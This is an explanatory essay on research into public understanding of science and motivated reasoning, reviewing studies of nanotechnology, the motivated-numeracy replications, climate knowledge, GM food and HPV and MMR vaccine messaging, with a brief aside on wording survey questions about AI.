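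Polls had found that people who said they knew about nanotechnology liked it more. According to *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), many researchers inferred from this that support would grow as more people heard about the technology. This "familiarity hypothesis" applied the deficit model to nanotechnology.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, give a fuller account of the same experiment, which they ran in December 2006 with 1,862 US adults. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits and a paragraph on risks, in random order. The benefits were stain-resistant clothing, faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The risks were that some of the materials might be harmful to breathe in and that invisible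 monitoring devices could threaten privacy. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher numbers for more favourable views.

On average the extra information changed nothing. The mean rating was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But the average hides movement in opposite directions:

| | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
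| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The groups did not differ reliably without the two paragraphs, but hierarchical individualists were more favourable by 0.24 points with them. A reader who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that people ignored the information.

The movement was small, at 0.16 points in each direction on a scale from 1 to 4. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the direction a researcher expects, and they compared many pairs of groups. Liberals and conservatives moved apart too, but Kahan and colleagues reported no significant divergence between Democrats and Republicans. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) describes another US experiment from 2006. A few paragraphs of basic information made men, Republicans and people with more than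 a high-school education more likely to switch from having no opinion to thinking the benefits were greater. This also suggests that the same text affects people differently, although the reported shift in this experiment was towards approval.

The 2006 results undermine the familiarity hypothesis in a second way. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, pornography and private gun ownership, and reading about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced those worries. Kahan and colleagues concluded that a third factor made people both relaxed about risk and curious about new technology. Individualism was a likely candidate, since individualists were more likely to be familiar with nanotechnology even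 after allowing for education, gender and race. A third factor could also explain the result of any survey in which people who say they know a lot about AI are less worried about it.

It is less clear whether the experiment shows an effect of allegiance. The incentive argument requires a group that has taken a position and might punish dissent. In 2006 most people didn't know what their friends thought of nanotechnology, and probably nobody at the Oklahoma refinery would have lost a friend over it. The participants seem to have worked out a view from their general values. Someone who thinks companies often hide dangers has a reason to take the paragraph on risks more seriously, and someone who thinks regulators exaggerate has a reason to discount it. Worldview did affect the participants' views, but this looks more like reasoning from prior beliefs than like loyalty to a group.

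Kahan and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become divisive, as nuclear power had, although they did not think this inevitable. A later experiment suggests that it remained less divisive than climate change. *Contested science* reports that 8.76% of people who read evidence about nanotechnology ended up with a more extreme version of their initial view, compared with 11.9% for climate change. Nearly all of those whose views on nanotechnology became more extreme had strongly believed in its benefits at the start.

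### Which issues polarise with education

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, compared six topics using 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a large, nationally representative US survey. They measured education in three ways: highest level of schooling completed, whether the person had taken science courses in both high school and college, and score on a science quiz. They checked whether the gap between liberals and conservatives was larger among people who ranked higher on each measure. Because they ran many tests, they counted a result only if its p-value was below 0.01.

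| | Gap grows with schooling | Gap grows with science courses | Gap grows with quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | Yes | Yes | No |
| Climate change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | No | No | No |
| GM food | No | No | No |

On stem cells, evolution and the Big Bang, the gap between religious liberals and fundamentalists also grew with at least one measure of education, but it did not on the other three subjects. So more education went with more polarisation on the subjects that already divided Americans by politics or religion. GM food was also controversial, but at the time neither politics nor religion predicted whether people would eat it. This fits Kahan's view that identity-protective cognition is confined to a few subjects.

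Even on divided subjects such as evolution and the Big Bang, people with higher quiz scores were more likely overall to accept the science, although the gap between liberals and conservatives on evolution also grew with their scores. People who trusted the scientific community more were also more likely to accept the science on each of the five subjects where Drummond and Fischhoff could include trust in the main analysis, and this link did not depend reliably on education, politics or religion.

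The result for climate change is the least secure of the six because it comes from only 141 people, compared with 2,058 for evolution. The survey also included five questions about the polar regions, which are closer to climate science than a general quiz is. Scores on those questions had no reliable link with polarisation, but with so few people the analysis could easily have missed a link.

Some of the survey's questions were also poor measures of what people believed about the science. The favourable answer on stem cells required agreeing both that the research was worthwhile and that the government should fund it, so a conservative who objected only to the spending would seem to reject the research. The question on evolution did not separate what people believed from what they knew scientists to believe, so a well-educated fundamentalist might understand the theory and still answer no.

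Drummond and Fischhoff offer three explanations for the pattern, and their data can't distinguish between them. Educated people may be better at defending what they already want to believe, as Kahan argues. They may also become more confident faster than they become more knowledgeable, and so take more extreme positions. This would explain why earlier studies found the same widening gap among people who only thought they knew a lot. Or they may be more likely to know which side their party or church has taken. In that case, education would widen the gap only after leaders had taken sides publicly. At the time of these surveys, few Americans could have said where their side stood on nanotechnology.

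## Replications and rival readings, 2015 to 2025

The claim that numerical skill makes political bias worse depended heavily on about 55 highly numerate Americans and one table about guns. Other researchers have since given similar tables to people in several countries. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted these attempts in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* before adding their own. One independent team had reproduced the pattern, six had failed to, including two studying COVID-19, and three had mixed results.

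In a successful Australian replication, *I'll See It When I Believe It*, Nurse and Grant (2020) gave 504 adults data on the risks of climate change. They found that highly numerate people used their skill to interpret the data in line with their attitudes. Kahan's team reported a similar pattern in a second, large online sample of its own.

Some other results are hard to classify. Stagnaro and colleagues list a 2021 replication by Persson and colleagues as mixed, but three of its authors later described it as unsuccessful. In a Swedish experiment with 1,211 people, more numerate participants showed less bias about whether refugees increase crime, but more bias about whether gender quotas hurt companies.

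The failed replications also vary in quality, and the one that started the argument was among the weakest. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, wrote in their abstract that they had failed to replicate the effect. Mark Brandt, writing on Kahan's website, objected that they had tested only 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative. Because each student solved several problems, the experiment could show whether students found one kind of problem harder than another, but with almost no conservatives, it could not show whether highly numerate conservatives differ from less numerate ones.

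Kahan made much the same objection in emails that the statistics blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) reprinted. Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word. Sloman defended it because they had tested a hypothesis from Kahan's paper with a similar method and found the opposite pattern. A reader of the post recalled a textbook problem that shows why small samples mislead here. Two researchers find effects of almost exactly the same size, one with 60 people (p = 0.03) and the other with 20 (p = 0.25). The second announces a failure to replicate because of the higher p-value, although the two results match.

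Kahan and Ellen Peters, his co-author on the original paper, replied in 2017 that a fair test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans. That is a reasonable objection to the study of 66 students but a weaker one to the larger experiments, some of which have other problems. One American team gave 1,202 online workers six problems each and found the same political bias at every level of numeracy. But the team had overlooked that one of the tempting shortcuts in its tables always led to the correct answer. Kahan's theory is that numerate people accept a shortcut when they like its answer and calculate when they don't. Because that shortcut and the calculation gave the same answer, the experiment could not have detected this behaviour.

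### The test that met Kahan's objection

Stagnaro and colleagues used the original numbers, in which the shortcuts mislead. In January 2022 they surveyed 2,355 people, about twice the original sample. The participants came from AmeriSpeak, a panel recruited by random sampling to represent the US population, and one of the original authors had confirmed that it was representative enough to answer the earlier criticism. The team also registered its plan in advance, which limited its freedom to pick a convenient analysis later.

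Each person got one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. People first gave their position on the topic and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read about a study comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not, and said whether the study's table of results showed that the policy had increased or decreased something, such as gun deaths. The correct answer was chosen at random.

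People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, by practically the same amount whether the correct answer suited their politics (a coefficient of 0.111) or conflicted with them (0.110). Kahan's theory predicts a clearly positive interaction between numeracy and an answer that suits one's politics, but the estimate was 0.002 (P = 0.94). It was also close to zero among liberal Democrats and among conservative Republicans.

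On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the median in numeracy, but only 2 points among those above it. This difference could be due to chance (P = 0.089), since each topic had fewer than 500 people on average, so it is weak evidence that numeracy protects people from bias. But the result is hard to reconcile with the 45-point bias that Kahan and colleagues estimated for highly numerate people. Taxation was the only topic where the pattern resembled the original, and that could also be due to chance (P = 0.069).

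A later climate experiment is less conclusive. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that people's attitudes biased their reading of two invented studies, and that more numerate people were better at telling the two results apart. The data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed the strength of that bias.

Studies keep finding the political bias itself, and not only on one side. In 2022, Guay and Johnston found little evidence that conservatives are more prone to it than liberals, as Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues note in their re-examination of that work.

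### When the arithmetic is done for people

The bias also depends on how much of the calculation people have to do themselves. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) showed people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism, then showed it to them again with help. In the first experiment, which had 974 participants in the UK, the help was a text on how to do the calculation, and it reduced the bias only slightly. In the second experiment, they added percentages to the table, which reduced the bias substantially. The equivalent in the skin cream problem would be printing 75% and 84% beside the raw counts.

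Seeing the problem a second time probably doesn't explain the improvement, since people in the first experiment also saw it twice. Easier numbers don't seem to be enough either. The American team with 1,202 participants had tried them, and even added row and column totals, but the bias remained. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that those participants still had to realise that they needed proportions and then work them out.

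If people misread the table to defend their group, they would have as much reason to reject a percentage as a count. Many seem instead to have relied on their expectations because they could not or would not do the calculation. But the result doesn't rule out group loyalty, since people might stop defending their group's position once the right answer is too obvious to deny.

### How prior belief can imitate loyalty

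A person who relies on expectations need not be protecting a group. In an invented example, a supporter and an opponent of gun bans both look at data in which crime rose after a ban. The supporter expects bans to work, so starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the data will show a rise. The opponent starts with odds of 4 to 1. Both calculate that crime rose, and both know they get problems like this right two times in three, so each should double their odds of a rise. The last column shows what happens if both are better at arithmetic and get nine in ten right, which multiplies the odds by nine.

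| | Before the sum | After a sum that is right 2 times in 3 | After a sum that is right 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the ban | 1 to 4 (20%) | 1 to 2 (33%) | 9 to 4 (69%) |
| Opponent of the ban | 4 to 1 (80%) | 8 to 1 (89%) | 36 to 1 (97%) |

If both are poor at arithmetic, the supporter still thinks a rise is unlikely and answers "fall", while the opponent answers "rise". They do the same sum and trust it equally, and neither is thinking about friends or party. If both are good at arithmetic, they both answer correctly. On this account, numeracy should reduce the political gap, as it appears to have done in the 2022 gun control results.

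Prior belief could also produce the original pattern, if numerate people hold firmer views. A numerate supporter who starts with odds of 1 to 12 on the correct answer can do the sum correctly, end at 9 to 12, or about 43%, and still get the answer wrong. Researchers have to measure what people believed beforehand to know which account is right.

Two people's beliefs can even diverge after they hear the same statement. Suppose both give a claim about a chemical spill a 50% chance of being true, and a government scientist then says it is true. One person has found such scientists right two times in three, and raises the estimate to 67%. The other has found them right only one time in three, as a Cumbrian sheep farmer might have by 1988, and lowers it to 33%.

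The problem of prior belief also affects another well-known experiment of Kahan's, from 2013, described in *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020). People took the Cognitive Reflection Test and then heard either that those who accept climate change tend to score higher on it, or that sceptics do. They rated the test as more valid when told that their own side scored higher, and this tendency was strongest among high scorers. But a person who already thinks climate sceptics are careless has some reason to doubt a test of careful thinking on which sceptics do well.

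People can also criticise evidence and still be influenced by it. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. These women criticised the research more than other people did, but still raised their estimate of their own risk substantially. Kahan's theory is about why people's beliefs differ, so an experiment that records only their opinion of the evidence can miss a change in those beliefs.

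Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs before and after giving people evidence. In the first of two studies, 501 US adults rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half of the statements favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans, and half of each set were true. One true statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. After rating each statement, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be right two times in three. They later rated all the statements again.

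This design gives an exact standard for how far people should change their minds. Someone who thought a statement 40% likely and then saw TRUE should double the odds from 2:3 to 4:3, and end at 57%. A politically biased person would move further than this for good news about their party, or not as far for bad news. In both studies, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended closer to the standard, and Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that these people were more politically biased.

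One limitation is that the signals consisted only of the word TRUE or FALSE, which gave clever partisans nothing to argue with. Real disputes involve flawed studies and experts with past records, and skilled reasoners might be more biased when they can choose which flaws to notice. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that their signals differ from the verbal arguments in earlier experiments.

When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for whether the correct answer matched a person's prior belief, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. A match with prior belief added another 6.1 points. Group loyalty probably accounts for part of the 8.1 points, but perhaps not all of it, because any rough measure of prior belief misses some of that belief's influence.

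This evidence supports Kahan's claim that people judge evidence in their side's favour, and loyalty to a group is a likely cause. His claim that skill reliably makes this bias worse has failed its largest and most careful test, and the experiments that seemed to support it have other explanations.

The survey pattern that Kahan set out to explain is better supported than his explanation. Tappin and colleagues list studies in which more educated or skilled partisans disagree more about climate, fracking, evolution and vaccine safety. Skilled partisans might disagree more because they have read different things or know better what their party thinks. Or the surveys might be measuring the wrong kind of knowledge.

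### Knowledge of science and knowledge of the climate

Joseph Árvai, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Climate change* (2016), complained that surveys like Kahan's measure general scientific literacy instead of knowledge of the climate, and that they use American political ideology as a stand-in for culture. Shi, Visschers and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge as a driver of public perceptions about climate change reassessed*, a paper on which Árvai also worked, tested climate knowledge in Canada, China, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the US. As Physics Today's *Different kinds of knowledge tied to concern about climate change* (2016) explains, they divided it into three kinds:

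- physical knowledge, such as how carbon dioxide is produced
- knowledge of causes, such as the effect humans have had on the climate
- knowledge of the consequences

In all six countries, people who knew more about the causes were more concerned, although the link was weakest in China. Knowledge of the consequences also strongly predicted concern. But greater physical knowledge was either linked to less concern or not significantly linked to it. Árvai suggested technical detail draws attention away from the people and places at risk. He also said culture played a relatively small role.

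That last claim conflicts with a much larger body of work. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (2016), which combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 nations, found that values, worldviews and political orientation predicted belief in climate change much better than education or self-assessed knowledge did. Both results could be right, because neither education nor self-assessed knowledge measures what someone knows about the climate.

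A more serious objection to treating beliefs about the causes of climate change as knowledge is that Americans' answers about whether humans are warming the planet may reflect their group allegiance more than their understanding. Kahan made this argument in 2015 in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, using evolution as his first example.

He gave about 2,000 Americans an 18-question science comprehension test covering facts, numeracy and reflective thinking. Among people with average scores, about 80% of the less religious agreed that humans developed from earlier species of animals, compared with about 30% of the more religious. Religious people who understood more science were no more likely to agree, and even one who scored in the top 1% had only about a 23% chance of giving the correct answer.

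Kahan then compared the original question with a version that began "According to the theory of evolution". The gap between religious and non-religious people disappeared, and in both groups those with higher comprehension were more likely to answer correctly. Many religious people therefore knew what the theory claims but did not accept it. Anyone using the original question to test knowledge would have underestimated what they knew.

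The same survey asked whether the earth is warming mainly because of human activity. At average comprehension, a liberal Democrat had almost an 80% chance of saying yes, and a conservative Republican less than 20%. At one standard deviation above average, the chances were 90% and 13%. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Constructing an “Ordinary climate science intelligence” assessment* describes a test meant to measure comprehension of climate science separately from such statements of belief. When Kahan used this kind of test, he found little disagreement between cultural groups about what climate scientists have established.

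This weakens the conclusion that Shi and colleagues drew from knowledge of causes. In Kahan's earlier work, answers about whether humans are causing warming, whether it will have bad consequences and how serious the risk is were so closely correlated that they formed a single scale with a reliability of 0.95 out of 1. If a "knowledge" question belongs on that scale, it will predict concern almost by definition. Physical knowledge, probably the kind least tied to taking a side, did not predict greater concern. But knowledge of causes predicted concern in all six countries, and American party loyalty can't explain the result in Switzerland.

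Kahan's interpretation also goes further than his results. The reworded question separates knowing what scientists say from agreeing with them, but it doesn't show why people disagree. A religious person may reject evolution to stay in good standing at church, or because they sincerely trust scripture more than biologists. A conservative may reject the climate answer because they distrust the people giving it. The first motive is identity protection, but the other two could be ordinary reasoning from different starting points.

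The wording problem applies equally to AI. Answers to a question about whether AI might escape human control would partly reflect which camp people belong to. It would be safer to ask respondents what people who fear loss of control think would happen, and to ask separately whether respondents agree.

### Explaining the mechanism and stating the consensus

Surveys can't show what happens when someone learns something. In 2016, the cognitive scientists Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported seven experiments on explaining the greenhouse effect. Before the explanation, almost none of the Americans they tested could describe the mechanism. In outline, sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the earth, which gives off the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb some of that light, so the heat takes longer to escape, and burning fuel adds more of these gases.

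Ranney and Clark found that between 2 and 45 minutes of teaching improved people's understanding of climate change and made them more likely to accept that it is happening. Acceptance rose among conservatives as well as liberals, with no sign of polarisation. A short list of striking statistics had a similar effect on acceptance, but misleading statistics reduced it. Because misleading information also changed people's views, these findings are encouraging for the deficit model only when the information is good.

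The link with physical knowledge in the six-country survey need not contradict this. Someone can know where carbon dioxide comes from without understanding how it warms the planet, and Ranney and Clark's explanation connects the two. They also chose what people learned, while the survey could only compare people who had learned different things for their own reasons.

Other researchers have tested the effect of telling people how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. In a US experiment with 1,104 people, those who came to think that more scientists agreed also became more likely to believe that climate change is happening, that humans are causing it and that it is worrying. These changes predicted more support for public action. Kahan's theory suggests instead that people whose group doubts climate change would dismiss the message and the two sides would move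 further apart. Later experiments have produced mixed results on how far the message reduces biased reasoning, but several found that it narrowed the political gap or at least did not widen it.

In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published the broadest test, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. This raised their estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so a reader of the message would give a higher estimate than a non-reader about 63 times in 100. Their own beliefs shifted much less, by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, so a reader would hold a stronger belief than a non-reader at most about 53 times in 100. The effect on worry was about 0.05 standard deviations and could have been zero.

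The message worked better among people who leaned right or had less trust in climate scientists, partly because they had more to correct. If these groups had been rejecting the evidence to protect their identity, it should have worked less well among them. A second version of the message, which added that most climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, did no better than the first.

People in all these countries therefore accepted a fact about scientists much more readily than they changed their minds about the climate, and the message did not directly increase their support for public action. Someone who opposes a carbon tax because of its cost has no reason to drop that objection on learning that 97% of climate scientists agree about the cause of warming. Belief in climate change itself has only a small to moderate effect on how willing people are to act on it, according to the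 56-nation meta-analysis.

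## GM food and vaccines, 2003 to 2026: an issue outside party politics and one drawn into it

Unlike nanotechnology, GM food is familiar and disputed, but the dispute barely follows party lines, whereas the one over climate change does. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* (McFadden, 2016) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 88% of American scientists thought GM foods were safe to eat, compared with 37% of US adults. This 51-point gap was wider than the 37-point gap on whether humans are warming the planet.

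### What strong opponents of GM food know

Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, randomly assigned 1,000 US adults to a survey about GM food or a matching one about climate change. The 501 people in the GM food survey rated their opposition and their concern from 1 (none) to 7 (extreme), and the team averaged the two ratings. Participants then rated how well they understood GM food and took a quiz of 15 true-or-false questions, five of them about genetics. Each answer scored between −3 (confident and wrong) and 3 (confident and right), so totals could run from −45 to 45.

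About 91% of people surveyed were at least somewhat opposed to GM food, and opposition did not reliably differ among liberals, moderates and conservatives. In the other survey, 499 people rated how strongly they rejected the view that humans are causing climate change and how unconcerned they were about it.

| | GM food | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Change in quiz score for each extra point of opposition | −1.35 | −0.38 (could be chance) |
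| Change in self-rated understanding for each extra point | +0.26 | +0.01 (could be chance) |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives in opposition | None detected | 2.3 points |

On average, people at 7 on the scale of opposition to GM food scored about eight points lower on the quiz than people at 1, but rated their own understanding about 1.6 points higher. Among the most extreme opponents, people who knew less tended to rate their understanding higher.

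These are averages, and the link between opposition and quiz score is fairly weak. The published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.21, so scores account for only about 4% of the variation in opposition. Many strong opponents probably did well on the quiz.

The average result in the climate survey hides a difference between political groups. Among liberals and moderates, people who knew less were more likely to reject the scientific consensus, as they were on GM food. Conservatives showed no such link, though their results leaned slightly in the opposite direction. On GM food, the link with knowledge did not depend on politics. In the equation from the first section, b1 matters for GM food, and neither b2 nor b3 is detectable.

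The European evidence is weaker. In a 2016 survey of Americans, Germans and French people, stronger opponents of GM food rated their own knowledge higher in all three countries, but they scored reliably lower on a genetics quiz only in the United States. Fernbach and colleagues suspected that their European samples had missed a real link, so they checked a larger European survey from 2005. In that survey, stronger opponents knew less in 20 of 25 countries, including France and Germany, where the correlations (−0.16 and −0.18) were about as strong as in the United States, although the data were over a decade old.

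In 2022, Nicholas Light, Fernbach and three colleagues extended the comparison to seven issues: climate change, nuclear power, GM food, vaccination, homeopathy, evolution and the Big Bang. They also asked about COVID-19 vaccines and measures such as masks. In general, the people furthest from the scientific consensus again knew least and thought they knew most. The pattern was weaker on issues tied to politics or religion, especially climate change.

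### Confidence, values and party

A scale that runs from no opposition to extreme opposition can't be used to tell whether enthusiasts are overconfident too. In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) therefore surveyed about 2,000 UK adults with questions that let them be strongly for or strongly against genetic science. People at both extremes felt they understood science better than people in the middle did, but only the strong supporters' quiz scores justified that confidence. Politics made little difference. Only 47 people were at the negative extreme on one question, and 29 on the other.

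Fonseca and colleagues also suggest how misplaced confidence could lead to opposition. Someone who is sure that only GM tomatoes contain genes might think those genes pass into whoever eats the tomato, as a pesticide might. That person is reasoning sensibly from a false belief, so a short biology lesson could plausibly change their mind.

But one of the two statements that Fonseca and colleagues used was that the people in charge of new genetic science "cannot be trusted to act in society's interests". Agreeing with that counts as a negative attitude to science, but the statement is a judgement about institutions, like the one Wynne's sheep farmers made, and knowledge of genetics could not show it to be wrong.

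The same objection applies to the American quiz. Someone may dislike the power that seed patents give to a few companies, or think it is wrong to alter the genes of a living thing, and neither view depends on a mistake about electrons or DNA. Fernbach and colleagues tested this objection by asking another 537 people for their main reason for opposing GM food. Of these, 73% chose food safety or health, and the link with knowledge held among that 73% alone.

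This answers the objection well but not completely, because people could choose only one main reason. Three of the same researchers had reported in 2016 that 71% of American opponents of GM food wanted it banned whatever its risks and benefits. Someone who would want a ban even if the food were perfectly safe may still name safety as their main reason, and may not change their mind on learning that it is safe.

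Some evidence also suggests that party matters a little. In McFadden's survey of about 950 Americans in 2013, Democrats were somewhat more likely than other people to agree that GM crops are safe, but so were strong Republicans, so the parties were not on opposite sides. People who knew more facts about GM food were also more likely to agree.

McFadden's figures also count against the idea that some people reject science in general. Of those who disagreed that GM crops are safe, 19% also disagreed that humans are warming the planet, compared with 17% of everyone else.

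### Teaching people how genetic modification works

If ignorance causes some of the opposition to GM food, teaching people about the technology should reduce that opposition. But in early experiments, published between 1998 and 2003, opinions became more polarised when researchers listed the benefits of GM food or told people it carried little risk.

*Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments that taught people the science of GM food without taking a side. The researchers first surveyed 677 Americans and found that scores on a quiz about GM food predicted attitudes towards it better than scores on a general science quiz (standardised coefficients of 0.22 and 0.14). Political orientation had almost no link with attitudes (0.01). The strongest predictor was a preference for natural food (−0.50), which is neither knowledge nor membership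 of a political group. Scores on the GM quiz also predicted attitudes in the UK and the Netherlands.

They then recruited 231 US undergraduates for a five-week experiment. For three of those weeks, half of the students studied short online lessons on genes, DNA and how scientists modify them. The lessons did not say whether GM food was safe, and they encouraged students to decide for themselves. The other half studied nutrition. The main results cover the 160 students whose data the team could compare before and after:

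| | GM lessons, before | GM lessons, after | Nutrition lessons, before | Nutrition lessons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about GM food (out of 14) | 4.8 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Favourable attitude to GM food | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Perceived risk of GM food | 3.67 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 3.52 |

After the lessons, a randomly chosen student from the GM group would have a more favourable attitude to GM food than one from the nutrition group about 61% of the time. Students who took the GM lessons also became more willing to eat particular GM foods. Their scores on an association test, meant to detect less deliberate reactions to GM food, showed no change.

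This is direct evidence for the deficit model, because the lessons were assigned at random. It also gives some reason to doubt Fernbach and colleagues' concern that the strongest opponents would be the least willing to learn. The lessons worked about equally well whatever a student's initial attitude, and students who knew the least at the start learned the most. But the team ran those comparisons only after reviewers suggested them, and 160 students are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

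It is less clear why the lessons worked. The students who took them gained only about 0.8 more correct answers than the others, and still got fewer than half of the questions right. Learning how genetic modification works may have been what mattered, as with the mechanism in Ranney and Clark's lessons on the greenhouse effect. Or several weeks of videos may have made GM food seem less strange. McPhetres and colleagues think the neutral tone helped, but they did not compare their lessons with a more persuasive version. They also measured attitudes soon after the lessons ended, so the change may not have lasted.

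### Two vaccines and two routes into law

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are viruses that can spread through sex and cause cancer. American health officials recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B, and most states made the vaccine compulsory without much argument. Kahan notes that over 90% of children were still getting the hepatitis B vaccine while state legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine.

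The HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, and officials recommended it for girls aged 11 or 12. Its manufacturer, Merck, helped pay for a campaign to make it compulsory in schools. Women's groups lobbied for the requirement, and traditional religious groups lobbied against it. The Texas legislature repealed the governor's order requiring the vaccine, and New Mexico's governor vetoed a bill that would have required it. By 2009, only Virginia and the District of Columbia required the vaccine.

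Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame the manufacturer's decisions for the political divide over the HPV vaccine. Health officials normally add a vaccine to school requirements through a routine administrative process that few people notice. The HPV vaccine went to state legislatures instead, where politicians had to take sides in public. On this account, Americans divided over the vaccine because the manufacturer's campaign turned it into a party issue, not because of what they knew or didn't know about it.

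This reading of the history is plausible, but the two vaccines also differed in who received them. Doctors give the hepatitis B vaccine mostly to babies. Parents find it much harder to ignore how a virus spreads when the vaccine is for girls about to reach puberty, so that vaccine might have caused a dispute however it was introduced.

### How the messenger changes the message

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested how such a division could develop. In 2007 they surveyed 1,538 US adults about the vaccine's safety, its benefits and whether it would encourage girls to have sex. They combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers mean more perceived risk relative to benefit.

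One group of about 250 people answered straight away. A second group of about 250 first read a short argument for vaccination and another against it. The argument for was that nearly half of sexually active Americans catch HPV, and that the vaccine protects against the types responsible for 70% of the cancers HPV causes. The argument against was that cervical cancer is rare, that girls might feel falsely secure and have unprotected sex, and that side effects might emerge later.

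| | No arguments | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.38 | 3.09 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.22 | 2.52 |
| Gap | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The same balanced text widened the gap between the groups by 0.41 points. Unlike in the nanotechnology experiment, both groups moved in the same direction. Both became more worried, but hierarchical individualists' worry rose more than twice as much. Balanced information about an unfamiliar product may alarm people simply because it includes dangers they had not considered.

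The other 1,032 people read the same arguments beside photographs of two invented professors, and could guess the professors' values from their book titles. One professor had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The researchers randomly assigned the arguments to the professors, so a traditionalist might argue for the vaccine and a feminist against it.

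People gave more weight to the professor whose values were closer to their own. The gap between the groups was large when each heard its usual position from a professor with similar values, but small enough to be due to chance when that professor argued the opposite position. The regression Kahan and colleagues published implies that the usual pairing nearly doubled the gap compared with two professors whose values were equally close to the reader's.

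This is probably the best evidence that a scientific question can become associated with a group because of who discusses it, but it is not clearly evidence of bias. A traditionalist might reasonably expect a feminist professor to support the vaccine whatever the data showed, and so learn little from her support. Support from another traditionalist is more surprising and therefore more informative. Worldview and the choice of professor together accounted for only 7% of the variation in answers, even though the book titles made each professor's politics unusually obvious.

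### A correction that worked and did not help

In June and July 2011, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, tested four messages about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) on 1,759 American parents. The messages came almost entirely from official health materials:

- evidence that the vaccine does not cause autism
- a description of the three diseases
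- pictures of children who had them
- a mother's account of her baby's stay in hospital with measles

A control group read about feeding birds. None of the messages made parents more likely to say they would give the vaccine to a future child. The pictures increased belief that vaccines cause autism, and the mother's story increased belief in serious side effects.

Parents who read the correction about autism were less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism, as the deficit model predicts. But among the third of parents who had been least favourable to vaccines, 45% of those who read the correction were very likely to vaccinate a future child, compared with 70% of those in the control group. These parents' average attitude was at the midpoint of the scale, so they were more lukewarm than hostile.

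Nyhan and colleagues suggest that these parents defended their attitude by thinking of other worries about vaccines, although the experiment did not record their thoughts. A parent who had never worried about autism might also have taken the message as a sign that there was something to worry about. Most other parents already intended to vaccinate, so no message could have raised their intentions by much. The experiment measured intentions, not behaviour. Later experiments on correcting vaccine myths have had mixed results.

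The finding shows that a false belief may not be why a person is reluctant to vaccinate. It provides little evidence about party, because Nyhan and colleagues grouped parents by their earlier attitudes to vaccines. Party would not have predicted those attitudes very well in 2011 anyway.

### How vaccines became a party issue

The Pew Research Center found no difference between the parties in 2009, when 71% of both Democrats and Republicans said that childhood vaccination should be compulsory. By 2014 a modest gap had opened, with 76% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans in favour. Pew has since asked a slightly different question, about whether healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school. The table shows the share who said yes, counting independents with the party they lean towards:

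| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 86% | 79% | 7 points |
| 2023 | 85% | 57% | 28 points |
| 2025 | 86% | 52% | 34 points |

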